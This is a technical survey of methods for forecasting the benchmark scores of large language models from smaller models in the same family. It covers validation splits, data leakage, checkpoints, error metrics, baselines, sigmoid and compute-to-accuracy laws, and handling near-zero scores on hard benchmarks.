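Smaller differences between forecasting methods are hard to settle with validation models. Lourie and colleagues compared ordinary scaling laws with a simpler version that used the same exponent for parameters and data. The simpler version forecast the loss of the validation models less accurately, but that of the test models slightly more accurately. A researcher choosing by the validation result would have rejected the version that did better on the test models, though the difference was too small for the choice to matter much.

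A validation model can also be unusual for its family. In their guide, Choshen and colleagues report that adding the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to the fit sometimes made loss forecasts worse, even though it was larger than the models already there. Cross-validation within the training models, which predicts each model from the others, did not reveal the problem. If such a model is the only validation model, the forecaster will favour whichever method happens to fit its quirks.

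Averaging repeated training runs can reduce this kind of noise. Van Adrichem and colleagues had several runs from different random starts at most compute levels of the Delphi ladder. For one of their methods, averaging these runs reduced the mean forecast error on a mathematics benchmark from 10.2 points, with a single run at each level, to 3.3 points. Users of released families rarely have this option. Choshen and colleagues recommend that developers instead spend the same money on training more sizes, each from a different random start, so that every run also adds information about the effect of size.

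The more methods a forecaster tries, the less reliably the lowest validation error predicts error on the test model. Suppose 20 methods are equally good, and their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 5 points. The method with the lowest validation error will miss the validation score by only about 0.3 points on average, but it will miss the test score by about 4 points, the same as the other 19. The errors of real methods are correlated, so the effect is usually weaker. Even so, a forecaster with one validation model should compare only two or three methods, chosen for good reasons.

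### Repeating the test with more and more models

When a family has few models, forecasters can test a method several times by repeating the split. Van Adrichem and colleagues fit the *n* smallest models of a family, forecast all the larger ones, then increase *n* and repeat. On the 12 compute levels of the Delphi ladder, this gave them nine training sets for one of their methods. Comparing the results shows whether forecasts improve as larger models are added to the fit, and at what point they stabilize. If a method forecasts well from four models but poorly from five, its success with four may have been luck.

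If the forecaster keeps the 72B model as the test model, Qwen2.5 allows six validation forecasts with at least three models in the fit:

- from models up to 3B, forecasts for 7B, 14B and 32B, at ratios of 2.3, 4.7 and 10.7;
- from models up to 7B, forecasts for 14B and 32B, at ratios of 2.0 and 4.6;
- from models up to 14B, a forecast for 32B, at a ratio of 2.3.

This eases the trade-off between matching the ratio and having enough models to fit. Three of the six forecasts have ratios similar to the 2.3 of a final forecast from the 32B model, and two have ratios similar to the 5.1 of one from the 14B model. The forecaster can choose the method using the forecasts whose ratios are similar to the final one's, and use the others to see how quickly the error grows with the ratio.

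The six forecasts are not independent, because the 32B score appears in three of them and every fit includes the smallest models. An unusual 32B model would skew half of the results in the same direction. Van Adrichem and colleagues report that their method beat a simple baseline on the largest model for 17 of 19 training sets, but those sets came from only five families, so those results are not independent either.

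A model cannot serve as an untouched test model once the forecaster has used its score to choose the method. If the forecaster includes the 72B score in the repeated splits and then picks the method with the lowest average error, that average will understate the method's true error.

### How information about the test models leaks into a forecast

A split by size can still fail if information about the test models reaches the forecaster some other way. This can happen when small models are distilled from the test model, or because of how the forecaster assembles the data.

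The most direct leak is to use some of the test model's own results. This can make a poor forecast look useful even if those results affect only the choice of method. When Ye and colleagues held back all results from the largest PaLM model, R² was 0.15. When they used a tenth of those results only to choose the predictor's settings and decide when to stop training it, R² on the rest rose to 0.57. For the largest GPT-3 model, the same change raised R² from 0.70 to 0.82.

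Checkpoints, the copies that developers save while a model is still training, cause the same problem. A 72B model saved after 90% of its training will score almost the same as the finished model, so all checkpoints of one model belong in the same set. Forecasting a model's final result from its own early training can be useful, but it is a different task. Choshen and colleagues found that a reliable forecast of final loss can take up to 30% of the full training run, so this method does not help a developer decide whether to start the run.

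The base and post-trained versions of a model can also end up in different sets, especially when a method pools data from many families. The two versions share all of their pre-training, so one can infer a good deal about the 72B base model from the score of Qwen2.5 72B Instruct. Polo and colleagues therefore remove one version from the training data when the other is in the test set.

They also avoid testing on an old generation when a newer one is in the training data. For example, they don't test on Llama 2 if the training data includes Llama 3, because the forecaster would then be using information about how Meta's models later improved, which nobody had when Llama 2 came out. Splitting by release date guards against this more generally and is essential for forecasts of a new generation.

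Another leak comes from choosing benchmarks after seeing the scores. For their main results, van Adrichem and colleagues left out any pairing of family and benchmark in which every model scored zero, and any in which every model scored above zero. In the remaining pairings, the small models fail and a larger one succeeds, which is the case their method is meant to handle. They state this rule and give the other results in an appendix. But a forecaster does not know in advance whether the large model will score above zero, so the main results do not show how often the method would predict a rise that does not happen.

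The choice of questions can have a similar effect. Some researchers shorten benchmarks by keeping the questions that best reproduce the full scores of past models. If the test model was one of those models, its answers have influenced the benchmark used to judge the forecast. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on these methods, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn that these selections may have less of an advantage over random ones when new models are much stronger than the old ones. A selection based on small models might therefore measure the largest model badly. The survey recommends checking a shortened benchmark on models that were not used to build it.

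### Using intermediate checkpoints as extra data

A family with five training models gives only five points if the forecaster uses finished models alone. Checkpoints can add many more, because each has a known number of parameters and has read a known number of tokens. Choshen and colleagues tested their value for forecasting loss with a collection of 485 models from more than 40 families. They fitted the formula

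L = E + A/sᵅ + B/tᵝ,

where s is the number of parameters and t the number of tokens read so far. The other five quantities come from the fit. For each family they left out the largest size, fitted the formula to checkpoints of the rest, and forecast the loss of the largest model over the last 30% of its training. Using several checkpoints near the target's end made the result less dependent on a momentary rise or fall in its loss.

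Fits that used checkpoints from most of the training run were substantially more accurate than fits that used only those from the end. Checkpoints from the very beginning were an exception, because loss is erratic there and sometimes rises. For some families, including Pythia and OPT (a family from Meta), the error was above 15% when the fit included all checkpoints, and dropped to between 4% and 10% when the researchers discarded those from the first 10 billion tokens. Discarding more made little difference. Training many small models partway was often a better use of compute than training a few large ones to the end.

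A hundred checkpoints from three models still cover only three sizes. They show in detail how loss falls with more tokens, but they add little about how it falls with more parameters, which a forecast for a larger model mainly depends on. Checkpoints from one run also share its random initialization and any quirks in its training, so their errors tend to be in the same direction.

The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, creates a further difficulty. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run, which reduces the loss. A checkpoint saved at 500 billion tokens in a longer run has not fully benefited from this, so it will generally have a higher loss than a model whose whole training was planned for 500 billion tokens. The formula treats the two as equal. Choshen and colleagues assumed that the difference was negligible and still obtained better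 forecasts, but they suggest that it may explain why early checkpoints fit badly. Lourie and colleagues, working with much smaller models, found that using runs with a lowered learning rate cut the squared error of their loss forecasts by 98%. The safest approach is to fit the formula with and without checkpoints and keep the version that better predicts the validation models' scores.

None of this shows that checkpoints improve forecasts of benchmark scores. The forecaster would have to run the benchmark on every checkpoint, and those from small models may all score no better than chance. Many releases, including Qwen2.5, contain no intermediate checkpoints.

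### Measuring the error

The most useful measure for benchmark scores is absolute error, the distance between the forecast and the actual score in percentage points. If the forecast is 70% and the model scores 64%, the absolute error is 6 points. Forecasters usually report the mean absolute error when they have several benchmarks or families. Polo and colleagues average the errors within each family first and then across families, so that a family with many models does not dominate the result.

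Recording whether each forecast was too high or too low also helps, because absolute error does not show a consistent bias. In the BIG-bench study, Ye and colleagues noticed that overestimates were a common mistake, including forecasts of sudden improvements that did not happen.

Choshen and colleagues use relative error, which divides the distance between the forecast and the actual value by the actual value. This works well for loss but is less suitable for benchmark scores near zero. A forecast of 2% for a model that scores 1% has a relative error of 100%, although it is only 1 point off. Absolute error understates misses near 100%. A forecast of 96% for a model that scores 98% is only 2 points off, but it implies twice as many wrong answers as the model actually gives.

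R² is a poor choice when there are only a few test models, as Videau and colleagues point out, because it depends on how much the actual scores differ from one another. Suppose three forecasts are each 3 percentage points too high. R² is 0.985 if the actual scores are 10%, 40% and 70%, but about −2.4 if they are 60%, 62% and 64%, even though the forecasts are equally accurate. Large models in one family often have similar scores, so R² can be very low even when the forecasts are close. In the BIG-bench study, the wide spread of scores across hundreds of tasks made a high R² easier to reach.

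### Baselines to beat

An error of 4 points is hard to judge without a baseline. The simplest baseline assumes that the large model will score the same as the largest training model. In the Qwen3 family, the 14B and 32B base models scored 61.0% and 65.5% on MMLU-Pro, so with the 14B as the largest training model, this baseline would have missed the 32B score by 4.5 points. A fitted curve with an error of 4 points would have been only half a point more accurate. The baseline is hardest to beat near a benchmark's ceiling, where extra size adds little to the score.

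For loss, extrapolation clearly improves on this kind of baseline. When Choshen and colleagues assumed that the target would only match the best smaller model, or the one trained with the most compute, the average error was 18%. The best scaling-law forecasts they typically obtained had an error of about 4%, which they consider close to the practical limit because results vary between random starts.

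A second useful baseline is a simple S-shaped curve fitted to the same scores, which shows whether a more complicated method forecasts better than a simple one. Van Adrichem and colleagues use a curve with two adjustable numbers. It can fail badly when the small models score near zero, because many different curves fit such scores equally well. Fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 Instruct models on AIME problems, it forecast a score of almost 100% for the 32B model, which scored 12%. Repeating the near-zero score of the larger training model would have missed by about 12 points at most. Beating the curve by a wide margin would therefore have proved little here, although van Adrichem and colleagues' own method beat both baselines, with an error of 3.0 points. Forecasters should report both baselines, using the same training models for each.

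### Forecasts published before training

A backtest on a released family always leaves some doubt, because the test scores are already public. Even a careful researcher may remember roughly how well the 72B model did and stop adjusting the method once the forecast looks about right. Papers can also report only the families where a method worked, and readers can't tell how many attempts went unpublished.

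Publishing the forecast before the large model finishes training removes most of these problems, because there is no score to leak. OpenAI registered its forecasts for GPT-4 on a set of programming problems this way, as Marin did for the loss of its largest Delphi model. So that readers can check the forecast, the developer should publish the training models and their scores, the fitted formula, the exact benchmark version, the test settings, and the planned size and token count of the new model. If the developer later changes the data or stops training early, readers can see that the forecast was for a different model.

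An advance forecast is only one test, and a poor method can pass it by luck. The evidence is stronger when the developer names several benchmarks beforehand and reports every result, including the misses. Most outside researchers cannot do this, but they can do something similar by publishing a forecast for the largest model in a series when only the smaller ones have been released.

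## Fitting a curve and reading off the forecast

Once the models to fit are chosen, the forecast depends on the formula used to extrapolate their scores to the larger size. The simplest formulas use only one score per model. Others use losses, results on individual questions or whole training histories, which outsiders often cannot get.

### A sigmoid of log compute

The usual S-shaped curve is a sigmoid:

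score = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = k × log₁₀ C + m.

C is training compute, k sets how steeply the score rises, and m sets where the rise happens. If the forecaster fixes the floor and the ceiling in advance, fitting the curve amounts to drawing a straight line. Each score converts into a value of z, called its logit:

z = ln((score − floor) / (ceiling − score)).

The forecaster fits a line to the logits, extends it to the target's compute and converts the result back into a score.

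An invented family of models with 0.5, 1.6, 5 and 16 billion parameters scores 12%, 20%, 31% and 45% on a benchmark. All four were trained on the same number of tokens, so log size can stand in for log compute. The models write out their answers instead of choosing from a list, so the floor is zero. With a ceiling of 80%, the largest model's logit is ln(45 / (80 − 45)) = 0.25. The table gives the other logits and the forecasts for two larger models.

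| Model | Score | Logit, ceiling 100% | Logit, ceiling 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12% | −1.99 | −1.73 |
| 1.6B | 20% | −1.39 | −1.10 |
| 5B | 31% | −0.80 | −0.46 |
| 16B | 45% | −0.20 | 0.25 |
| 50B | forecast | 0.39, or 60% | 0.88, or 57% |
| 500B | forecast | 1.58, or 83% | 2.20, or 72% |

The least-squares lines are z = −1.632 + 1.190 × log₁₀ s for the 100% ceiling and z = −1.355 + 1.317 × log₁₀ s for the 80% ceiling, with s in billions of parameters. At 50 billion, log₁₀ s is 1.699, so the first line gives z = 0.39 and a score of 100 / (1 + e^(−0.39)), about 60%. The second gives z = 0.88 and a score of 80 / (1 + e^(−0.88)), about 57%.

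Both curves match all four known scores to within half a point. Their forecasts are 3 points apart at 50B and 11 points apart at 500B, so a developer planning the 500B model needs to know which ceiling is right.

Suppose the developer trains the 50B model and uses it for validation. On a benchmark with 500 questions, the standard error of a score near 58% is about 2.2 points. Even if one of the curves is exactly right, the measured score will land closer to the other curve's forecast about one time in four. With 5,000 questions, the standard error falls to about 0.7 points and the chance of choosing the wrong curve to less than 2%. But that holds only for a choice between these two ceilings. A ceiling of 90% leads to forecasts of 58% at 50B and 78% at 500B, and even 5,000 questions would not reliably distinguish it from the other two. This calculation also ignores noise in the four smaller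 models' scores, which makes the choice harder.

Van Adrichem and colleagues tested the plain sigmoid, with its floor at zero and its ceiling at 100%, on GSM8K, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Its median error was 21 points. The small models score near zero in these cases, so the result is weak evidence of how well the curve would work for a family like the invented one.

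### How many parameters a few models can support

A sigmoid with a free floor and ceiling has four parameters. Four models can determine them only if their scores span the curve from near the floor to near the ceiling. The invented scores stop at 45%, so they provide almost no information about the ceiling.

A small change in one score can move the fitted ceiling a lot. With the floor at zero, a sigmoid that passes exactly through the 1.6B, 5B and 16B scores has a ceiling of about 101%. If the 16B model had scored 44% instead of 45%, the ceiling would be 81%, and at 43% it would be 69%. On 500 questions, a difference of 2 points is within one standard error, so the precise ceiling that a fitting program reports mostly reflects luck in the 16B model's test.

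The following limits are rules of thumb for a family with one score per model.

| Models in the fit | Numbers to estimate | What to do about the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | Fix the floor and the ceiling in advance |
| 4 | 2 | Fix both, then repeat with another plausible ceiling |
| 5 | 2, or 3 if the scores clearly level off | Otherwise fix the ceiling |
| 6 | 3 at most | Fix the floor, and estimate the ceiling only if the largest models are near it |

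The floor is usually easy to set because it is the score from guessing. To estimate the ceiling, a forecaster can check a sample of questions for errors in the answer key. The ceiling also cannot be much lower than the best score of any released model.

Methods with more parameters need more information from each model. Van Adrichem and colleagues fit six parameters to as few as two models, but they test each model at eleven levels of help, so two models give 22 scores.

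A developer who can choose which sizes to train should favour the two ends of the range. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, compared ways of dividing a fixed budget between model sizes. Their forecasts had the smallest errors when most of the runs were at the smallest and largest sizes. They were forecasting loss for different mixtures of training data, but the same probably applies to benchmark scores, because points far apart fix the slope of a line better than points close together. A few models in the middle are still needed to show whether the line bends.

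### Forecasting in two steps

The two-step forecast predicts a loss from training compute, then accuracy from that loss. Meta used it in 2024 to forecast Llama 3's accuracy on only one benchmark, ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. Its researchers first had to train many small models to find the best size for each compute budget. They then related training compute to the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, and used a sigmoid to convert that probability into accuracy.

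Another early version, also from 2024, forecast an average over many tasks. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, related the average share of wrong answers to L, the loss on a general collection of web text:

error rate = ε − k × e^(−γL).

The fit gives the three constants ε, k and γ, and the curve is a power law in perplexity. The researchers forecast the average error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 17 tasks to within 0.05% of its value, using one-twentieth of the target model's compute. Forecasts for single tasks were much worse. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, the forecast missed the actual error rate by 26% to 82% of its value, depending on the training data.

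Forecasts that are too high on some benchmarks and too low on others can cancel out in an average, so an accurate average is weak evidence that the forecast for any one benchmark is accurate. The average forecast was also sensitive to which models were included, and its error rose from 0.05% to 10.64% when Gadre and colleagues left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the second step.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, set out to forecast scores on individual tasks with little compute. They targeted two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. They built a ladder of 16 smaller models by training four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, at 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. The whole ladder took 5.2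 × 10²¹ FLOPs, just under 1% of the compute for the two targets together. The largest ladder run used about 1/80 of the 7B model's compute and about 1/200 of the 13B model's.

The forecast for each task works as follows.

1. Measure the task loss of every ladder model, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes.
2. Fit L = E + A/sᵅ + B/tᵝ to these losses, where s is parameters and t is tokens.
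3. Fit accuracy = ceiling − d / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) to the losses and accuracies of about 1,400 checkpoints. Here d is the height of the curve, L₀ its midpoint and k its steepness.
4. Put the target's s and t into the first formula, and put the resulting loss into the second.

The second fit can fail when the data are noisy. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) note in *Item Response Scaling Laws* that the result can also depend on the starting values given to the fitting program. Bhagia and colleagues made the fit more stable by smoothing the checkpoints, dropping those from the first 10% of each run, and adding an artificial point with zero loss and perfect accuracy. That point pulls the ceiling towards 100%, and the fitted ceilings were all 99% or 100%.

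The table gives the absolute errors in percentage points. It also includes a second version that replaced the task loss with the loss on C4, a collection of web text.

| Task | Questions | 7B, task loss | 13B, task loss | 7B, C4 loss | 13B, C4 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
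| Social IQa (social situations) | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 |

With the task loss, the average error was 3.8 points for the 7B model and 4.2 for the 13B. Forecasts for four tasks were within about 2 points, while both ARC forecasts were around 10 points too low. The ARC errors started in the first step, which predicted too high a loss. By the formula fitted to the small models, going from 1.3 to 6.9 billion parameters lowers the loss by about 0.10 on MMLU but only 0.03 on ARC-Challenge. The larger models did much better on ARC-Challenge than that small drop suggested. On OpenBookQA the predicted loss was close, and most of the error came from the step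 from loss to accuracy.

Bhagia and colleagues found a warning sign that a forecaster can check before training the target model. Tasks on which the largest ladder model's loss varied more over its last ten checkpoints tended to have larger errors in the second step, with a correlation of 0.82 for the 7B target. The correlation covers only ten tasks, including two that the researchers left out of the main results because they were noisy.

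The C4 loss had a lower average error, about 2 points for the 7B model and 3.5 for the 13B, mostly because it did far better on ARC. Bhagia and colleagues still recommend the task loss because it did better on the two benchmarks with the most questions and should suit tasks that look less like web text. A forecaster with validation models could use them to choose between the two losses for each task.

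These results apply when the option with the lowest loss is taken as the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. When the model has to pick a letter from a list instead, small models score near chance, so the ladder couldn't be used for the second step. The researchers predicted MMLU scores in that format to within half a point, but only by using checkpoints from the first half of the 7B model's own training and the first quarter of the 13B's.

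Li and colleagues extend the second step by replacing the single loss with a weighted sum of losses on many sets of text. Their formula fitted 14 benchmarks closely. This makes sense for a test like MMLU, which draws on several abilities at once. The formula needed more than 200 sets of text, each with its own weight, so it is practical only for a developer with many checkpoints.

### From compute straight to accuracy

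In December 2025, researchers at Apple argued that the detour through loss does more harm than good. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, forecast accuracy, Q, with two adjustable numbers:

−ln Q = a × C⁻ᵇ, or equivalently Q = e^(−a × C⁻ᵇ).

This curve is S-shaped too, and the logarithm of −ln Q falls in a straight line against the logarithm of compute. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as zero:

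Q′ = (Q − guessing score) / (1 − guessing score).

They estimated the guessing score by averaging the scores of ten tiny models, each trained with less than 10¹⁷ FLOPs. For the main fit, they used models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, with budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and dropped any result less than 5 points above the guessing score. They then forecast the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K.

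The invented family's four scores of 12%, 20%, 31% and 45% give −ln Q values of 2.12, 1.61, 1.17 and 0.80. A straight line through the logarithms of these values fits the four scores to within one percentage point, and forecasts 55% at 50B and 73% at 500B. Although this curve has a ceiling of 100%, its forecasts are closer to those of the sigmoid with a ceiling of 80%, because it approaches its ceiling more slowly than a sigmoid does. The choice of formula can therefore affect the forecast as much as the choice of ceiling.

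In a separate comparison on their own models, Krajewski and colleagues report an average error of 1.5 points for the direct law. Two-step forecasts had average errors of 4.4 points when the second step was a straight line and 4.7 when it was a sigmoid. They attribute the larger errors to the second step, which can magnify a small mistake in the predicted loss.

The step from loss to accuracy can magnify an error where its curve is steep and shrink one where it is flat. In one variant of the ladder study, Bhagia and colleagues used a loss that also takes the wrong options into account. On PIQA, accuracy rises from chance to 83% as this loss falls from 0.69 to 0.65, so a 0.6% error in the 13B model's loss became a 2.9% error in its accuracy. With the ordinary task loss on CommonsenseQA, where the curve is flatter, an 11.7% error in the 7B model's loss led to only a 4.2% error in its accuracy.

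Another objection to forecasting in two steps is that models with the same loss do not always have the same accuracy. In *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, smaller models could outscore larger ones with the same training loss. On GSM8K, models trained at a constant learning rate did better than models with the same loss whose learning rate had fallen during training. These results are for general training loss, and loss measured on the benchmark's own answers may be less affected.

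Bhagia and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about direct forecasts. When they merged their two steps into a single formula, the average error rose above 30 points. But the merged formula had seven adjustable numbers for 16 finished models, and it could no longer use the intermediate checkpoints. On CommonsenseQA, the fitted curve did not change with model size. Their result is a good argument against fitting seven numbers to 16 models, but not against a law with two adjustable numbers.

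Forecasting directly from compute was also more accurate in a separate test by ByteDance, where Xu and colleagues work. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the average error over eight benchmarks was 3.1 points, compared with 5.3 points for forecasts through training loss.

The direct law has been tested on shorter extrapolations than the ladder, though. Its largest target had 6.7 times the compute of the biggest fitted model, compared with about 80 and 200 times in the ladder study. The basic formula also requires a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, which many released families do not keep. When the ratio varies, Krajewski and colleagues replace the right-hand side with A/sᵅ + B/tᵝ. This version had an average error of 1.8 points on held-back models, but it has four adjustable numbers and needs models that vary in both size and tokens.

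A more flexible direct formula, which has six adjustable numbers and lets the trend change slope once, had a slightly higher average error of 2.5 points. It beat the two-number law on six of the twelve benchmarks, so the simpler law is not the true shape of the trend for every benchmark. The simpler law is still the safer choice for a family with four or five models, because six adjustable numbers would fit any four or five scores perfectly.

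### Grouping questions by how they scale

A benchmark's score is an average over questions, and a formula that fits each question may not fit the average. Suppose a model answers one question correctly with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. Its expected score is 50%, but averaging the two losses and converting the result back to a probability gives √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30%. The gap disappears when the questions are equally hard, so Xu and colleagues sort them into groups of similar difficulty before fitting.

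Their method has four steps.

1. Run every small model 100 times on each question. A question's list of success rates, from the smallest model to the largest, describes how it scales. A clustering program then groups questions with similar lists, keeps at least ten in each group and sets outliers aside.
2. Fit a curve to each group. Drop any group whose curve hardly rises, or whose ceiling is too low.
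3. Extend the remaining curves to the target's compute, and average them according to the number of questions in each group.
4. Convert this partial score into a score for the whole benchmark, using a smooth curve that passes through 0% and 100%.

The curve for each group is

score = g + (1 − g) × e^(−a × C⁻ᵇ − c),

where g is the guessing score. This is Krajewski and colleagues' law with its correction for guessing, plus an extra constant, c, that can lower the ceiling.

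ByteDance trained eight small models of 122 million to 12 billion parameters and used them to forecast the benchmark scores of a 70-billion-parameter model, which had 27 times the compute of the largest small model. The paper's abstract reports an average error of 1.36 points over eight benchmarks, but its results table gives 1.63, which is also the average of the eight errors listed there. The largest error was 2.38 points.

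Much of this accuracy depends on the last step, in which Xu and colleagues fixed the shape of the conversion curve using the results of another large model that ByteDance had trained on similar data. When they used Alibaba's Qwen2-72B instead, the average error was almost the same, at 1.59 points. Without any such model, the error rose to 3.96 points, worse than the direct forecast's 3.1 points. The method therefore needs a finished model about as strong as the target. Such a model is easy to find when the target is an ordinary 70B model, but may not exist when a developer is training the strongest model yet.

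Xu and colleagues also tested whether allowing a ceiling below 100% helps. Removing the constant c raised the final error from 1.8 to 4.0 points on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks from BIG-bench, and from 1.4 to 3.9 on MMLU-Pro. It made little difference on MATH. This is evidence against always assuming a ceiling of 100%, but a family of four models with one score each usually provides too little data to determine the right ceiling.

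Sorting questions into groups requires far more testing than the other methods, and the benchmark must have enough questions to fill the groups. The researchers say the method does not suit multiple-choice tests, where a model can guess correctly, and that its theory does not cover models that reason at length before answering.

Truong and colleagues give every question its own curve instead. They borrow item response theory, which testing organisations use to compare people who took different exams. Each model has an ability, θ, and each question j has a difficulty, zⱼ, and a number dⱼ for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The forecast score is the average over all questions of

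1 / (1 + e^(−dⱼ(θ − zⱼ))), where θ = a × log C + b.

Only a and b are specific to the family being forecast. The question values come from other models' earlier answers, so a and b can be fitted even when the family has few models. The one-time work of estimating those values used 6,612 checkpoints and 37,682 questions. After that, 50 questions per benchmark were enough to compare models about as reliably as conventional methods, or better. This result tests ranking, so it does not show how many points off a forecast for a larger model would be.

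### A neural network trained on past accuracy curves

All these methods begin with a formula that a person chose. NeuNeu, the method in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, replaces the formula with a small neural network that has learned from past training runs. Its inputs are a model's accuracy at each checkpoint so far, the amount of compute between checkpoints, and the probabilities the model assigns to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. It outputs a range of likely accuracies at a later point in the same run.

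The researchers trained the network, NeuNeu, on 144 runs from DataDecide, with models of 90 million to 1 billion parameters and 66 tasks, giving 9,504 accuracy curves. They then gave it the first 20% of new runs and used it to forecast the other 80%. The average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic laws, which convert average loss into accuracy with a sigmoid. NeuNeu also did better on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, far larger than any in its training data.

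The comparison gave each method a different advantage. The logistic laws used the true later loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict, while NeuNeu used the new run's own early accuracies, which were not an input to the logistic laws. A version of the network without token probabilities achieved about 90% of the improvement, so most of the gain came from the accuracy history and the more flexible model.

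NeuNeu forecasts the rest of a run that has already started, so its error of 1.99 points cannot be compared directly with the errors of forecasts for larger models that nobody has trained. In the opening example, NeuNeu would need data from the first fifth of the 70B run. If the developer trains every model on 2 trillion tokens, that fifth takes about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOPs, more than training the 1B, 3B and 8B models combined.

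## When the small models score near zero

All the curves described so far depend on small models whose scores have begun to rise. On a hard benchmark, the small models may all score close to the floor, which leaves the forecaster almost no trend to extrapolate.

### How floor scores leave the curve undetermined

Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to the AIME scores of only two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. It forecast about 100% for the 32B model, which scored 12%. The small models scored 0.175% and 0.665% over 4,096 attempts at each of the 60 problems. The forecasting experiment used only ten attempts per problem, or 600 per model, so these rates amount to about one and four correct answers, which provide very little information. The table shows what a sigmoid through both scores forecasts for the 32B model when the counts change slightly.

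| Correct out of 600, 0.5B model | Correct out of 600, 1.5B model | Forecast for the 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4% |
| 1 | 4 | 24% |
| 1 | 6 | 60% |
| 0 | 4 | almost 100% |

Because a sigmoid never quite reaches zero, when the smaller model gets nothing right, the fitting program can always improve the fit by making the curve steeper, until it forecasts near-certain success at every larger size. A model with some ability can easily score zero by chance. If its true success rate is 0.175%, it will get none of 600 attempts right about a third of the time.

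More attempts remove most of this noise, but a sigmoid through the more precise scores of 0.175% and 0.665% forecasts 22% for the 32B model, which is still about 10 points too high. The forecast is also extremely sensitive to the sigmoid's floor. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right 0.1% of the time. Setting the floor at 0.1% instead of zero raises the forecast from 22% to 62%.

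Forecasts can also be too low. On GSM8K, a sigmoid fitted to Delphi models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOPs gave a score 13 points too low for the model trained with 10²³ FLOPs. Adding models trained with up to 10²² FLOPs reduced the error only to 12 points.

When small models score near zero, their training checkpoints may not show a useful trend either. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) tracked OLMo models of several sizes as they trained on the same data, from 250 billion to 3.75 trillion tokens. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy rose steadily with training in the 13B and 32B models. In the 1B model, accuracy was very noisy and the fitted line sloped downwards.

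Whether a small model scores no better than chance depends on the benchmark. Koh and colleagues cite Du and colleagues (2024), who found that models with 300 million to 3 billion parameters scored at chance on MMLU and GSM8K but improved smoothly on TriviaQA and HellaSwag. Even within one model family, a forecaster may therefore need a special method for some benchmarks, while an ordinary curve is enough for others.

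### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers disagree about why scores stay flat and then jump. Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if models perform at chance up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond it. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that the choice of metric may create the jump, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Accuracy on a task can jump even when the probability of each correct token improves smoothly.

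Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model must get every token right. If its chance of getting each token right rises in even steps through 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, its accuracy goes from 0.1% to 0.6%, 2.8%, 10.7% and 34.9%. Judged by accuracy alone, the model seems to barely improve at first and then jump.

Defenders of emergence reply that some tasks still jump under a continuous metric. Du and colleagues argue that certain abilities appear only once a model's pre-training loss falls below a threshold, whether or not the metric is continuous. The jump would still be predictable in principle, because loss is fairly easy to forecast. But a forecaster can locate the threshold only after some model has crossed it, and no model has done so in a family whose scores are all near zero.

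Both sides may be right about different tasks. Even where Schaeffer and colleagues are right, accuracy is still hard to forecast. In the ten-token example, a forecaster who predicts 92% accuracy per token when the true figure is 90% will forecast 43% accuracy on the full answer instead of 35%.

### Soft metrics

A soft metric is a continuous measure, such as the probability of the correct answer, that can improve while accuracy stays near zero. This remedy takes the least compute, because the model processes a reference answer once instead of generating many answers. The forecaster needs access to the model's token probabilities and a suitable text to score.

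How informative the loss is depends heavily on the text used to measure it. Koh and colleagues found that the 1B OLMo model's loss on MATH500 reference answers fell smoothly during training, although its accuracy did not improve. On benchmarks whose reference answers looked unlike ordinary training text, the loss was at least as noisy as accuracy. Stock phrases such as "I hope it is correct", which an earlier method included in its reference texts, also made the loss less informative.

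Koh and colleagues instead measured loss on reasoning written by a much stronger model, giving more weight to the tokens that the stronger model was confident about. Using this metric, they predicted the accuracy of 13B and 32B models from the 1B model with average errors of 1.3 to 1.5 points. But they fitted the relationship to the larger models' own accuracies at some points in training and predicted their accuracies at the remaining points. The metric therefore contains useful information about larger models, but the result does not show how accurate a forecast would be before any large model exists.

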